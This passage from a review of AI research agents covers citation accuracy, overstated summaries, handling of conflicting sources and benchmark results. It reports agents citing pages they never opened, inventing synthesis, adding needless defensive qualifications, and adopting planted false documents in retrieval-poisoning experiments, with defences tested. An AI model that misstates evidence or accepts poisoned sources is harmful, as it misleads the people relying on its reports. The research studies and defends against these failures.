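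GPT-5 gave the best scores to models from OpenAI, its own developer, so it may have favoured them. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked its own developer's agent last, which is evidence against a strong effect. But none of the 73 claims came from a Claude model, so the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models depends on GPT-5's judgement alone.

In a separate test of whether the passages collected by SmoothScore were useful, the researchers had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their ResearcherBench reports without searching again. GPT-5 graded the results against criteria that experts had written for the benchmark. The original reports scored 68.3 for Luna and 64.4 for Sonnet 5, and revising them without extra material added about one point or less. With the SmoothScore passages, the scores rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points. The full cited documents gave similar gains of 4.1 and 9.7 points but used five to ten times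 as much text. The revised reports were two to three times as long as the originals, which may have helped them meet more of the criteria.

### Citing pages without opening them

An agent can't report a source's qualifications if it hasn't read them. Singha Roy and colleagues checked the logs from ResearcherBench and found that Luna had opened only 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%). In 45 of its 65 reports, it opened none of the documents it cited. It wrote mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or about a hundred words.

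Sonnet 5 opened 34 of the 1,458 documents it cited (2%), but this figure isn't directly comparable with Luna's. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers could count only the pages that the model fetched separately. Sonnet 5 may also have received a lot of text from the search results.

Opening pages doesn't guarantee careful conclusions either. QUEST visited 74% of the documents it cited on ResearcherBench, far more than any other system with available logs, yet it smoothed more than Luna, Sol or the two Claude models on most benchmarks. When QUEST visits a page, GPT-5-mini reads it and returns only an extract chosen to suit what QUEST was looking for, which could easily leave out an inconvenient limitation.

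*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) found the same habit in questions about single facts, using 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. With its usual web search, Luna answered 53.6% of the time without opening a page. For example, Enrique Lores became head of PayPal on 1 March 2026. Asked that August whether Alex Chriss was the head, Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website.

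Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations identical search results. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. The cited page contradicted the answer in 6.4% of snippet-only cases and 2.3% of cases where the model had opened the page. Differences between models may explain part of this gap, because the least accurate model, Qwen3-8B, also opened the fewest pages.

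A more direct test used outdated claims about sport. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 when it had to find the right page itself, but none when the researchers put the page in its prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the number fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16. When the researchers examined Qwen3-8B's layers, they found that in some of its failures the current answer was ahead midway through, but the outdated one overtook it in the last layers.

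Abstracts may cause a milder version of the snippet problem, because authors often state their results more firmly there than in the body of the paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B rate how firmly each section of about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, the discussion was the most cautious section. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections were about equally firm. All the journals came from one publisher and no person checked the ratings, but the result suggests that an agent could repeat an abstract accurately and still sound more certain than the full paper justifies.

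### Full documents and instructions work best together

To find out whether reading more would reduce smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write their reports again for 61 of the ResearcherBench questions. They varied two things. In some versions, the model received the full text of the documents that its original report had cited, with web search turned off. In some, the prompt also included instructions on calibration, which means matching the strength of a conclusion to the strength of the evidence. These told the model to

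- give the conditions under which a result was shown;
- point out disagreement between sources;
- avoid building a stronger conclusion out of separate findings; and
- avoid conclusive language unless the sources clearly justify it.

| Version | Luna: average score | Luna: claims scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: average score | Sonnet 5: claims scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with web search | 1.95 | 29% | 2.54 | 61% |
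| Instructions only | 1.88 | 26% | 2.23 | 44% |
| Full documents only | 1.80 | 23% | 2.38 | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 1.52 | 12% | 1.78 | 25% |

Together, the documents and instructions cut material smoothing by more than half for both models. Either one alone did much less. A model that has only snippets can't describe conditions the snippets leave out, and a model that has the full text may not mention them unless asked.

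The instructions describe almost the same faults that SmoothScore penalises, so some of the gain could come from more careful phrasing rather than a better reading of the evidence. Phrasing can't explain all of Luna's gain, because its share of smoothed claims hardly changed when it had the instructions without the documents. The reports with both changes were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals and contained only slightly fewer conclusions, so the improvement didn't come from saying less.

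With the documents and instructions, a claim could become less smoothed without becoming vaguer. One question was how an AI system can learn new tasks without losing old skills. The original claim was that protection of the important parts of the model should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". It scored 4 for smoothing because some of the cited studies had frozen parts successfully. The new claim was that the important parts should be protected, either by freezing them or with softer constraints. It scored 1 and was at least as useful to the reader.

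In the revision test, the full documents cited in a report came to about 117,000 tokens for Luna and 324,000 for Sonnet 5. If that is too expensive, a developer could try supplying only the passages that support or limit each conclusion. In the same test, these passages improved report quality as much as the full documents did, but the researchers didn't measure whether they also reduced smoothing.

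### Overstated summaries of single papers

A model can overstate the evidence even when summarising a single paper. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original texts. The newest results date from March 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models, but the study clearly shows how small changes in wording broaden a finding.

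Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three such changes. A summary can drop a limit on who or what the finding applies to, move the finding from the past tense to the present, or turn it into a recommendation. In one of their examples, a study found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group and left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

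Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When the models were simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 89 for Llama 3.3 70B, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 46 for DeepSeek. Depending on the prompt, these three models' rates were 26 to 73 percentage points higher than the abstracts' rate. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained 40 broad conclusions, twice as many as the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

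The models also did worse than expert human writers. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by several GPT models and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest that specialists write for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The models might have compared better with university press offices, which have reasons to promote their own research.

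Prompting the models not to introduce any inaccuracies almost doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, and DeepSeek's excess rose from 26 to 67 points. This seems to conflict with the benefit of instructions in the SmoothScore experiment, but both the models and the instructions were different. An instruction to give the conditions of each result specifies what to change, which a general request for accuracy doesn't do.

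A broad sentence can be correct. "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" is in the present tense and has no stated limits, and decades of trials support it. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original text had used each broader wording, not whether the evidence justified it. Their percentages therefore measure departures from the source, some of which would be harmless.

More recent models still seem to favour broad wording. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, had 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rate 18 research conclusions. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated the findings as less widely applicable than laypeople did, while both models rated them as more widely applicable. When asked how to report a typical positive result, ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared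 with 6% for people. DeepSeek, like most people, preferred "This study suggests". Choosing between four sentences differs greatly from writing a report, but ChatGPT-5's preference is consistent with the smoothing in longer texts.

### When caution goes too far

Some newer models make the opposite mistake. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. It counted qualifications with no basis in the text the model was given, such as an added remark that the results "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion. Among paragraphs that analysed results, the originals had 0.04 of these per 100 words. When the models were asked to make the paragraph hold up under peer review, the rate was 0.08 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.48 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.30 for GPT-6 Astra.

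The added caution was sometimes right. Two PhD students checked a sample of GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers. They agreed that 18 changes withdrew a claim by the authors. Both considered 13 of these justified and one unnecessary. The smaller qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60 of them, mostly from GPT-6 Astra, and both found 36 redundant, 16 justified and 3 wrong.

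Requests to check the claims led the model to add unsupported qualifications, but requests to polish the language did not. Even when told to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants, which is close to the calibration instructions above, GPT-6 Astra added far more of these qualifications than when polishing. The model saw only one paragraph of each paper, so it couldn't check whether the rest of the paper made them unnecessary. An agent with the full documents might do better.

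AI reviewers may reward unsupported qualifications. When Liao and colleagues had another model delete only those qualifications from the revised paragraphs, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10, though some of that drop may come from content lost in the deletions. Four human readers, who each saw only one version of any paragraph, rated GPT-6 Astra's cautious revisions lower for ease of reading, on average, than its polished versions.

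SmoothScore does not penalize a report for saying too little. "Trees may affect street temperatures in some places" would probably score 1, although it is useless to a town council. GPT-5.6 Sol had one of the lowest smoothing scores but also added more unsupported qualifications than Claude Opus 5.5, so part of its lead over the Claude models may come from cautious wording. To distinguish accuracy from caution, a test would also have to count the well-supported conclusions that a report weakens or leaves out.

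## Sources that conflict or are false

An overstated conclusion often leaves out a disagreement between sources. For example, the writer of the street tree report could conclude that trees cool any town only by ignoring the study of the windy coastal town. A careful author who notices a conflict checks whether the sources measure the same thing, weighs their quality, and tells the reader what disagreement remains.

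### An example with two figures

Sources differ widely on how much bitcoin activity is criminal. A 2019 study estimates that about 46% of bitcoin transactions are, while Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency payments, puts illicit activity at less than 1% of total cryptocurrency transaction volume. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these two real figures as a test case.

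An agent might read two conflicting pages many searches apart and never compare them. It might also merge them into a vague statement that fits neither. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls this second error source blending.

The figures differ in date and in the currencies they cover. The first is also a share of transactions, while the second seems to be a share of the money moved, which is what "volume" usually means. Both can be true if criminal payments are small. For example, if 460 of 1,000 transactions are criminal and worth $20 each, and the other 540 are legal and worth $2,000 each, criminal payments make up 46% of the transactions but only 0.8% of the money ($9,200 of $1,089,200). Averaging the two published figures would give 23.5%, which is neither a share of transactions nor a share of money.

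*DataRecycle* (2026) describes a tool that compares data from web pages and builds tables from it. In one example, it finds power capacities of 116.8 and 32.5 gigawatts. It records them separately because the first is a cumulative total and the second is the amount added in a year. If sources contradict each other, it shows the user the competing values and where they came from.

The agent should then look at how each source identified criminal transactions and how old its data is. Source quality matters most on subjects such as health and money, where bad advice can do serious harm. But in *Verified Misguidance* (2026), most of the models tested chose unsuitable sources almost twice as often on these subjects as on others.

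A good report might read: "A 2019 study classed about 46% of bitcoin transactions as illegal. Chainalysis puts illicit activity below 1% of the volume of all cryptocurrency transactions. The figures cover different periods and currencies and may count different things, so they do not show that crime has fallen." *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) uses a similar standard in a test with 73 numerical conflicts planted in business documents. To pass, a report must point out the discrepancy, say that someone needs to resolve it, and compare the numbers correctly.

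A report should not present every difference between sources as a debate. According to *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), a model should answer directly when its sources agree, and combine them without suggesting they disagree when each gives part of the answer. A report should describe both sides when researchers disagree, as they do about whether fasting helps people with diabetes. But a television season has one release date, and presenting a wrong date as a second opinion would mislead readers.

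### How often agents ignore contradictions

Yu and colleagues reduced an agent's work to searching, fetching and stopping. To see how agents handle conflicting sources in practice, they examined 100 traces (full records of an agent's steps) from each of two open research systems. They used GPT-5 to look for three kinds of error, and one trace could contain several.

| Error | Open Deep Research, running GPT-5 | Step Deep Research, running Step-3.5-Flash |
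|---|---|---|
| Ignored contradictions or relied too heavily on one source | 10 | 23 |
| Invented synthesis: claims the evidence did not support | 25 | 80 |
| Drift from the question | 51 | 7 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

Open Deep Research's errors came mostly from losing track of the user's question or instructions, while Step Deep Research's came mostly from filling gaps in its evidence with invented material. The comparison is weak because GPT-5 was both the judge and the model behind Open Deep Research, so it may have missed or leniently scored errors like its own. The systems also differ in design and model, and either could explain the difference in errors.

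The counts for ignored contradictions are hard to interpret. They include traces in which the agent relied too much on one source, and they don't show how many of the 100 tasks involved conflicting sources. If only 30 did, 23 failures would be a very high failure rate.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the two main faults of Step Deep Research, ignored contradictions and invented synthesis, can trigger each other. Their counts give little support for this. Of the system's 23 traces with ignored contradictions, 18 (78%) also contained invented synthesis, about the same as the 80% rate across all its traces. In Open Deep Research, nine of the ten traces with ignored contradictions also contained invented synthesis, compared with 25% of all its traces, but ten traces are too few to be conclusive.

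### One-sided answers and unsupported statements

*DeepTRACE*, an ICLR 2026 paper by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, tested commercial products with 303 questions. Specialists contributed 135 questions from their own fields. The other 168 were debate questions that lean towards one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

For each answer, GPT-5 splits the text into statements and marks those that help to answer the question. Software then downloads every source the product lists, leaving out the roughly 15% that it can't open. The results go into two tables, or matrices, with a row for each statement and a column for each source:

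- In the citation matrix, *C*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if statement *i* cites source *j*, and 0 if not.
- In the support matrix, *S*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the judge finds that source *j* supports statement *i*, whether or not the statement cites it.

Comparing the matrices gives two citation measures:

citation accuracy = Σ *C*<sub>ij</sub>*S*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ *C*<sub>ij</sub>

citation thoroughness = Σ *C*<sub>ij</sub>*S*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ *S*<sub>ij</sub>

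In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are sound, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The judge finds ten pairs in which a source supports a statement, so the answer's thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

The other six measures are

- unsupported statements, the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports;
- uncited sources, the share of listed sources that no statement cites;
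- source necessity, the share of listed sources needed to support the answer;
- relevant statements, the share that help to answer the question;
- one-sided answers, the share of answers to debate questions that don't include points both for and against; and
- overconfident answers, the share that are one-sided and also use the most confident language.

The table shows results from 27 August 2025, so they describe products more than a year old.

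| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Search products** | | | | | |
| You.com | 51.6% | 19.4% | 30.8% | 68.3% | 24.4% |
| Bing Copilot | 48.7% | 29.5% | 23.1% | 65.8% | 20.5% |
| Perplexity | 83.4% | 81.6% | 31.6% | 49.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 90.4% | 70.7% | 47.0% | 39.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5 with search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |
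| **Deep research agents** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| You.com Deep Research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| You.com ARI | 0.0% | not given | 62.9% | 39.3% | 96.8% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |

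Narayanan Venkit and colleagues say in their summary that citation accuracy ranges from 40% to 80%. Most agents fall in that range, but You.com ARI is just below it and GPT-5 with ordinary search is well below it. Their paper lists Gemini's agent at 50.3% in the table and 40.3% in the text.

Deep research made answers more cautious in their wording but not reliably more balanced. The share of Perplexity's answers that were overconfident fell from 81.6% to 5.6%, but its research agent still gave one-sided answers to 63.1% of debate questions. Copilot became far more one-sided in its research mode. GPT-5's agent argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should ban it, and against a ban when asked why we shouldn't. Both are fair readings of the question asked, but a user who asks only one may not learn that there is another side. The measure is crude, since a single opposing sentence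 makes an answer count as balanced.

The figures for unsupported statements are the least trustworthy part of the table. For GPT-5's agent, GPT-5 with search and You.com ARI, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%, though there is no reason to expect this from the definitions. In Perplexity's agent, listed sources supposedly support only 2.5% of relevant statements, yet 58% of its citations are accurate. These figures are hard to reconcile and may reflect a calculation error. In a check of 100 cases, the judge's verdicts on support also correlated only moderately (0.62) with human verdicts.

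### Measuring whether a report acknowledges a conflict

DeepTRACE can show that an answer leaves out one side of a debate, but not whether a particular sentence ignores a source that contradicts it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure this directly. (This is a third Liu, not the one who measured verifiability or the one who studied handoffs.) Their method has three steps:

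1. A model splits the response into short factual claims.
2. It compares each claim with each source separately and decides whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant.
3. Software counts the claims that have at least one source on each side.

Let *D*<sup>+</sup> be the number of sources that support a claim and *D*<sup>−</sup> the number that contradict it. The two scores are

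CS-C = the share of claims for which *D*<sup>+</sup> and *D*<sup>−</sup> are both above zero

CS-R = the average over all claims of *D*<sup>−</sup> / (*D*<sup>+</sup> + *D*<sup>−</sup>)

Lower scores are better for both CS-C and CS-R. If four of six claims have sources on both sides, CS-C is 0.67. CS-R also reflects how evenly the sources divide. A claim with three supporting sources and one contradicting source contributes 0.25, while an even split contributes 0.5.

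A report can improve its scores by acknowledging that its sources conflict, because partial support counts as support. Suppose studies found that trees cooled streets in three towns but made no difference in a windy coastal one. The coastal study contradicts the claim "Trees cool streets", but if the report states both findings in one sentence, each study supports part of it.

On 2,293 test cases, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of those it reported were real. The researchers examined 50 of its errors and attributed 28 to wrong labels in the test data.

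They then gave three models conflicting sources on 100 disputed subjects and asked for three-paragraph reports. About half of the claims had sources on both sides, with CS-C scores of 0.51 for GPT-5.4-Mini, 0.53 for GPT-5.4-Nano and 0.54 for Qwen3-32B. A short instruction to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered these scores by at most 0.02. Detailed rules about attributing claims and pointing out conflicts did no better overall and raised Qwen's score to 0.56.

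Some of this apparent failure may come from how ConflictScore works. If a report states that one study found a benefit and another found none, ConflictScore's first step may split this into two claims, each with a source against it. The report then scores badly for including both findings, as a good author would. ConflictScore is probably better for finding passages to check than for ranking systems.

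ConflictScore can also help a model correct itself. In a test with two-choice questions about common misconceptions, four models answered from search results, received a list of the conflicts, and answered again. Accuracy rose by one to four percentage points. But one model had correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and only importing and selling it are illegal. After seeing that several official-looking pages disagreed, it switched to the wrong answer. ConflictScore gives every source equal weight, so a few bad pages can outweigh a good one.

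### How one false document can change a conclusion

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested what happens when an agent finds a convincing but false document. For each of the 100 DeepResearch Bench tasks, they had DeepSeek-V4 Pro make up one false conclusion, and they checked by hand that it was false. The same model then wrote documents supporting that conclusion, in different styles and under the names of institutions of varying authority. The researchers kept only the 5,933 documents that were judged misleading in all five further checks, each done by a model with web search.

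The researchers added these documents only to the search results of the agents under test and published none of them on the open web during the experiment. The agents were DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running three different models. The researchers counted a final report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely mentioned it or rejected it. The model judge agreed with human labels on 99.7% of 300 reports.

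Without the documents, no report reached the false conclusion. With one document, an average of 54.7% of reports did. The agents did not seem to need repeated confirmation, since the average peaked at only 61.0% with three documents and was 58.3% with five.

An agent can avoid a false conclusion in two ways: by never finding the document or by rejecting it. Zhu and colleagues separate the two:

share of reports misled = share of tasks in which the agent finds a false document × share of those in which it adopts the conclusion

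In WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro found a false document in 72% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55% of all tasks. Qwen3.5-397B found one in 98% of tasks but adopted its conclusion in only 51.0% of those, or 50% of all tasks. The overall rates are similar, but Qwen was much better at rejecting false documents once it found them.

Agents trusted documents more if they looked like academic papers or carried the name of a prestigious institution, though documents that looked like social media posts still misled agents in 37.5% of reports. Timing had a larger effect. False information was about twice as likely to reach the conclusion if it arrived just before the agent wrote the final report as it was if it arrived at the start of the research, probably because the agent had less chance to find other evidence. Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as local files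 and could still search the web, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three.

These percentages are not rates for ordinary use, because the researchers made sure a relevant false document was available. Some of the false claims were also unusually hard to refute. One was about a nonexistent feature of a chemistry program, and few people would bother to write online that the feature doesn't exist.

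### Ignoring evidence already in hand

In *DRNOISE* (2026), the evidence needed to reject a false claim is always available. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. No single document gives the answer, but an agent can work it out from certificates and delivery records. The test adds one ordinary-looking article that names the wrong supplier.

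Across 100 tasks, this one false article reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%. In a detailed check, GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every task, but it made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It often seems to have stopped once it had a ready-made answer. When the researchers put all the records and the false article in its prompt, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly, so it could usually resolve the conflict when it had all the records.

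### How well defences work

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow. The first was an instruction, given before the research began, to treat information as unverified, base important claims on primary or independent sources, and qualify or omit anything with weak support. The second had another agent check the finished report claim by claim and correct it.

| Defence | Reports misled, lowest to highest of three models |
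|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction before research | 37–57% |
| Check after writing | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both defences helped, but the results depended heavily on the model. Combining them worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For Intern-S1-Pro, the combination left 62% of reports misled, slightly more than with either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same collection of sources, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation.

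General instructions to verify had a limited effect in *DRNOISE* too, raising the number of tasks GPT-5.4 answered correctly from 12 to 28 out of 100. Telling the model to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised it to 64 or 67, depending on the wording. This advice closely matched the trap in the test, so it might help less elsewhere. Still, looking for the original data behind a summary is sensible for any agent, and a developer could require it before the agent starts writing.

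### Faithful citations to false pages

An agent that accepts a false page and cites it accurately still scores well on the usual citation measures. Under FACT, for example, the claim that engine oil needs changing every 3,000 miles would count as supported if the cited page repeats this old rule, even though it no longer holds for many modern cars.

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested the FACT score on 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false, each with a web page that supports it. As they replaced more of the true claims with false ones, the score stayed close to 100%, even when every claim was false. They call the mistake of treating such a score as a sign of truth the "Citation-Alignment Fallacy".

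Because the researchers chose pages that matched the claims, the experiment shows what FACT measures but not how often agents cite false pages. The bitcoin figures are one of their 15 pairs, with 46% as the false claim and less than 1% as the true one. These two figures may measure different things, so even a fact-checking test can count a difference in definition as an error.

*Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) compares ordinary research reports written by AI agents with high-quality Wikipedia articles. LangChain's research agent, running GPT-4.1, had the lowest rate of contradicting its own cited sources (2.94%) but the highest rate of contradicting Wikipedia (24.69%). Wikipedia can be wrong, but a difference this large suggests that the agent was accurately repeating poor sources.

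Ben Avraham and colleagues' alternative is to check each claim against a new web search, ignoring the report's own citations. A judge weighs the evidence for and against the claim, and the score is

factuality = (supported + 0.5 × partly supported) / (supported + partly supported + contradicted)

This score fell roughly in proportion to the share of false claims. But it excludes claims that the judge can't confirm or refute, so an invented detail that no page mentions may not lower the score.

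A new search can also repeat the original mistake, because several pages may copy one false source and look like independent confirmation. Fabricated references gain credibility in a similar way when published papers cite them. A checker therefore needs to trace matching claims to their origin and count five articles that repeat one survey as a single source.

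## How results vary across models, search depth and tasks

A published citation score depends on the model, the software that runs it, the task and the judge's rules. In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues at PwC published results for 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. They varied the model and kept most of the other factors the same.

### Working links, relevant pages and accurate claims

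Software pairs each sentence with the pages it cites, and each pair goes through three yes-or-no tests:

- Link Works checks that the address returns a readable page. A dead link fails, and so does a page behind a paywall or one that blocks automated visitors.
- Relevant Content asks a model judge whether the page covers the same topic as the sentence. The judge sees up to 5,000 characters of the page.
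- Fact Check asks a model judge to compare the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The sentence fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't contain the information or leaves the judge uncertain.

If the street tree report said that shaded streets were cooler on July nights and cited Lindqvist and Hale, the citation would pass the first two tests and fail the third. The table shows 12 of the 14 models, ordered by Fact Check.

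| Model | Reports completed | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
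| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Across the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed Fact Check. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the sentence citing it is accurate.

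Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 research questions, but each model was probably tested on only about 30, because all 14 completion rates are multiples of one-thirtieth. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, completed 83.3% of its reports, whereas 108 out of 130 would be 83.1% and 109 would be 83.8%. If each model had about 30 questions, Pixtral Large's Fact Check score would come from just five reports.

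With samples this small, gaps of a few points between models mean little, but Claude Opus 4.5's 23-point lead over its successor, Opus 4.6, is less likely to be due to chance. GPT-5.4 also did worse than GPT-5.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5, so newer versions were not reliably more accurate.

OpenAI's models wrote the most citations and Anthropic's wrote the most accurate ones, which Onweller and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between the number of citations and their accuracy. They place Google's models in between, but Google's two models averaged 47% on Fact Check, slightly below OpenAI's four (50%) and well below Anthropic's five (62%). Three companies are too few to establish a trade-off, since their models differ in many other ways.

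Two scoring rules probably make Fact Check harsher than a human reader would be. The software applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. If a paragraph opened with "Many residents like street trees" and ended with the July temperatures and a link to the paper, the paper would also have to support the remark about residents. The test also checks one page at a time, as FACT does, so a sentence that needs two sources together can fail twice.

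### Does more searching make citations less accurate?

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues limited how many tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as one search) an agent could make. They don't report how many citations each result covers, so the table also gives the smallest number that could produce the published percentages.

| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4: Fact Check | GPT-5.4: fewest citations | Claude Opus 4.6: Fact Check | Claude Opus 4.6: fewest citations |
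|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 14 | 80.0% | 5 |
| 10 | 45.9% | 98 | 74.4% | 39 |
| 30 | 43.0% | 135 | 69.2% | 13 |
| 50 | 38.0% | 142 | 61.2% | 49 |
| 70 | 35.5% | 107 | 61.7% | 47 |
| 100 | 37.2% | 43 | 58.7% | 46 |
| 150 | 16.7% | 120 | 57.9% | 19 |

GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% between the lowest limit and the highest, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. The average drop, which the paper gives as 42%, is in percentage points (61.9 for GPT-5.4 and 22.1 for Opus 4.6). GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its initial score and Opus 4.6 lost 28%.

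The researchers attribute the result to information overload, meaning that the more sources a model has to combine, the more often it attaches a fact to the wrong one. That explanation is plausible, but several others fit the same figures.

Claims may also get harder to support as an agent searches more. After two searches, it may have little to report except that tree-lined streets are cooler, whereas after 150 it can describe the difference by town and time of day, which gives the judge more details to reject. A longer search also produces more sentences that combine several sources, and Fact Check penalises these even when the sources jointly support them.

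Truncation could have a similar effect. The paper mentions the 5,000-character limit only for Relevant Content. If Fact Check used the same shortened pages, it would reject facts that appear after the cutoff. An agent that searches longer may take more of its facts from deep inside long documents.

Small samples are a particular problem for Claude Opus 4.6. If its first result means four correct citations out of five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 96%. For its last result, 11 out of 19, the interval runs from 36% to 77%. Chance could then explain the whole difference between the first and last results, although the fairly steady decline between them makes this less likely. GPT-5.4's decline is too large to be explained by chance if its citations were independent. But they may come from only a few reports, and one bad report could contain dozens of failures.

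The 17% also looks low next to GPT-5.4's 47.7% in the main test, where the models from the three large companies made 73 to 211 tool calls. If that range is per report, the main test involved about as much searching as the deepest settings here, with much better results. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that a higher limit didn't help either model, and weaker evidence about how much it hurt. The test would be firmer if it required the same facts at every limit, so that only the amount of searching changed.

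### Seeing more of each source

In the July 2026 study of the small model Qwen3-4B, Chaganti varied how much of each source the model read, rather than how many sources it read. Each of the 63 tasks used the title and abstract of a machine learning paper as the research question, and the papers it cited counted as the correct sources. The model received either those cited papers or the results of its own search, with each source cut to between 400 and 1,500 characters.

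Chaganti measured the share of cited claims that their sources supported, and also a combined score:

trustworthy coverage = share of cited claims supported × share of the right papers cited

| Characters per source | Claims supported, right papers | Claims supported, search results | Coverage, right papers | Coverage, search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 37% | 45% | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 800 | 51% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.22 |
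| 1,200 | 52% | 57% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 1,500 | 58% | 58% | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Most of the improvement came between 400 and 800 characters. At 1,500 characters, the model supported its claims equally well whether it searched for papers or received the right ones directly, so the two versions would score the same on a test of citation support alone. But the model cited only about 40% of the right papers when it searched, compared with 60% when it received them directly. The search caused most of this loss, because it found only 43% of the right papers. The model cited more than nine in ten of those.

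Repairing a draft afterwards didn't solve the problem either. In a separate test with shorter reports, removing unsupported claims raised the share of claims that were supported from 44% to 69%, but the share of the right papers that the reports cited fell from 39% to 27%.

Longer extracts also raised scores under a second judge, from 44% to 61% with search results and from 42% to 65% with the right papers, but the two judges agreed on only 75% of individual verdicts. The first few hundred characters of a paper are mostly its title and abstract, so some of the gain may come from reaching the main text rather than from the extra length itself. The results also come from one small model, run with a single random seed.

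The results of the two experiments are compatible. An agent has a limited context window, so each added source can leave less room for the others. A developer who wants accurate citations could try having the agent read fewer pages more fully, although neither study tested that directly.

### What the surrounding software changes

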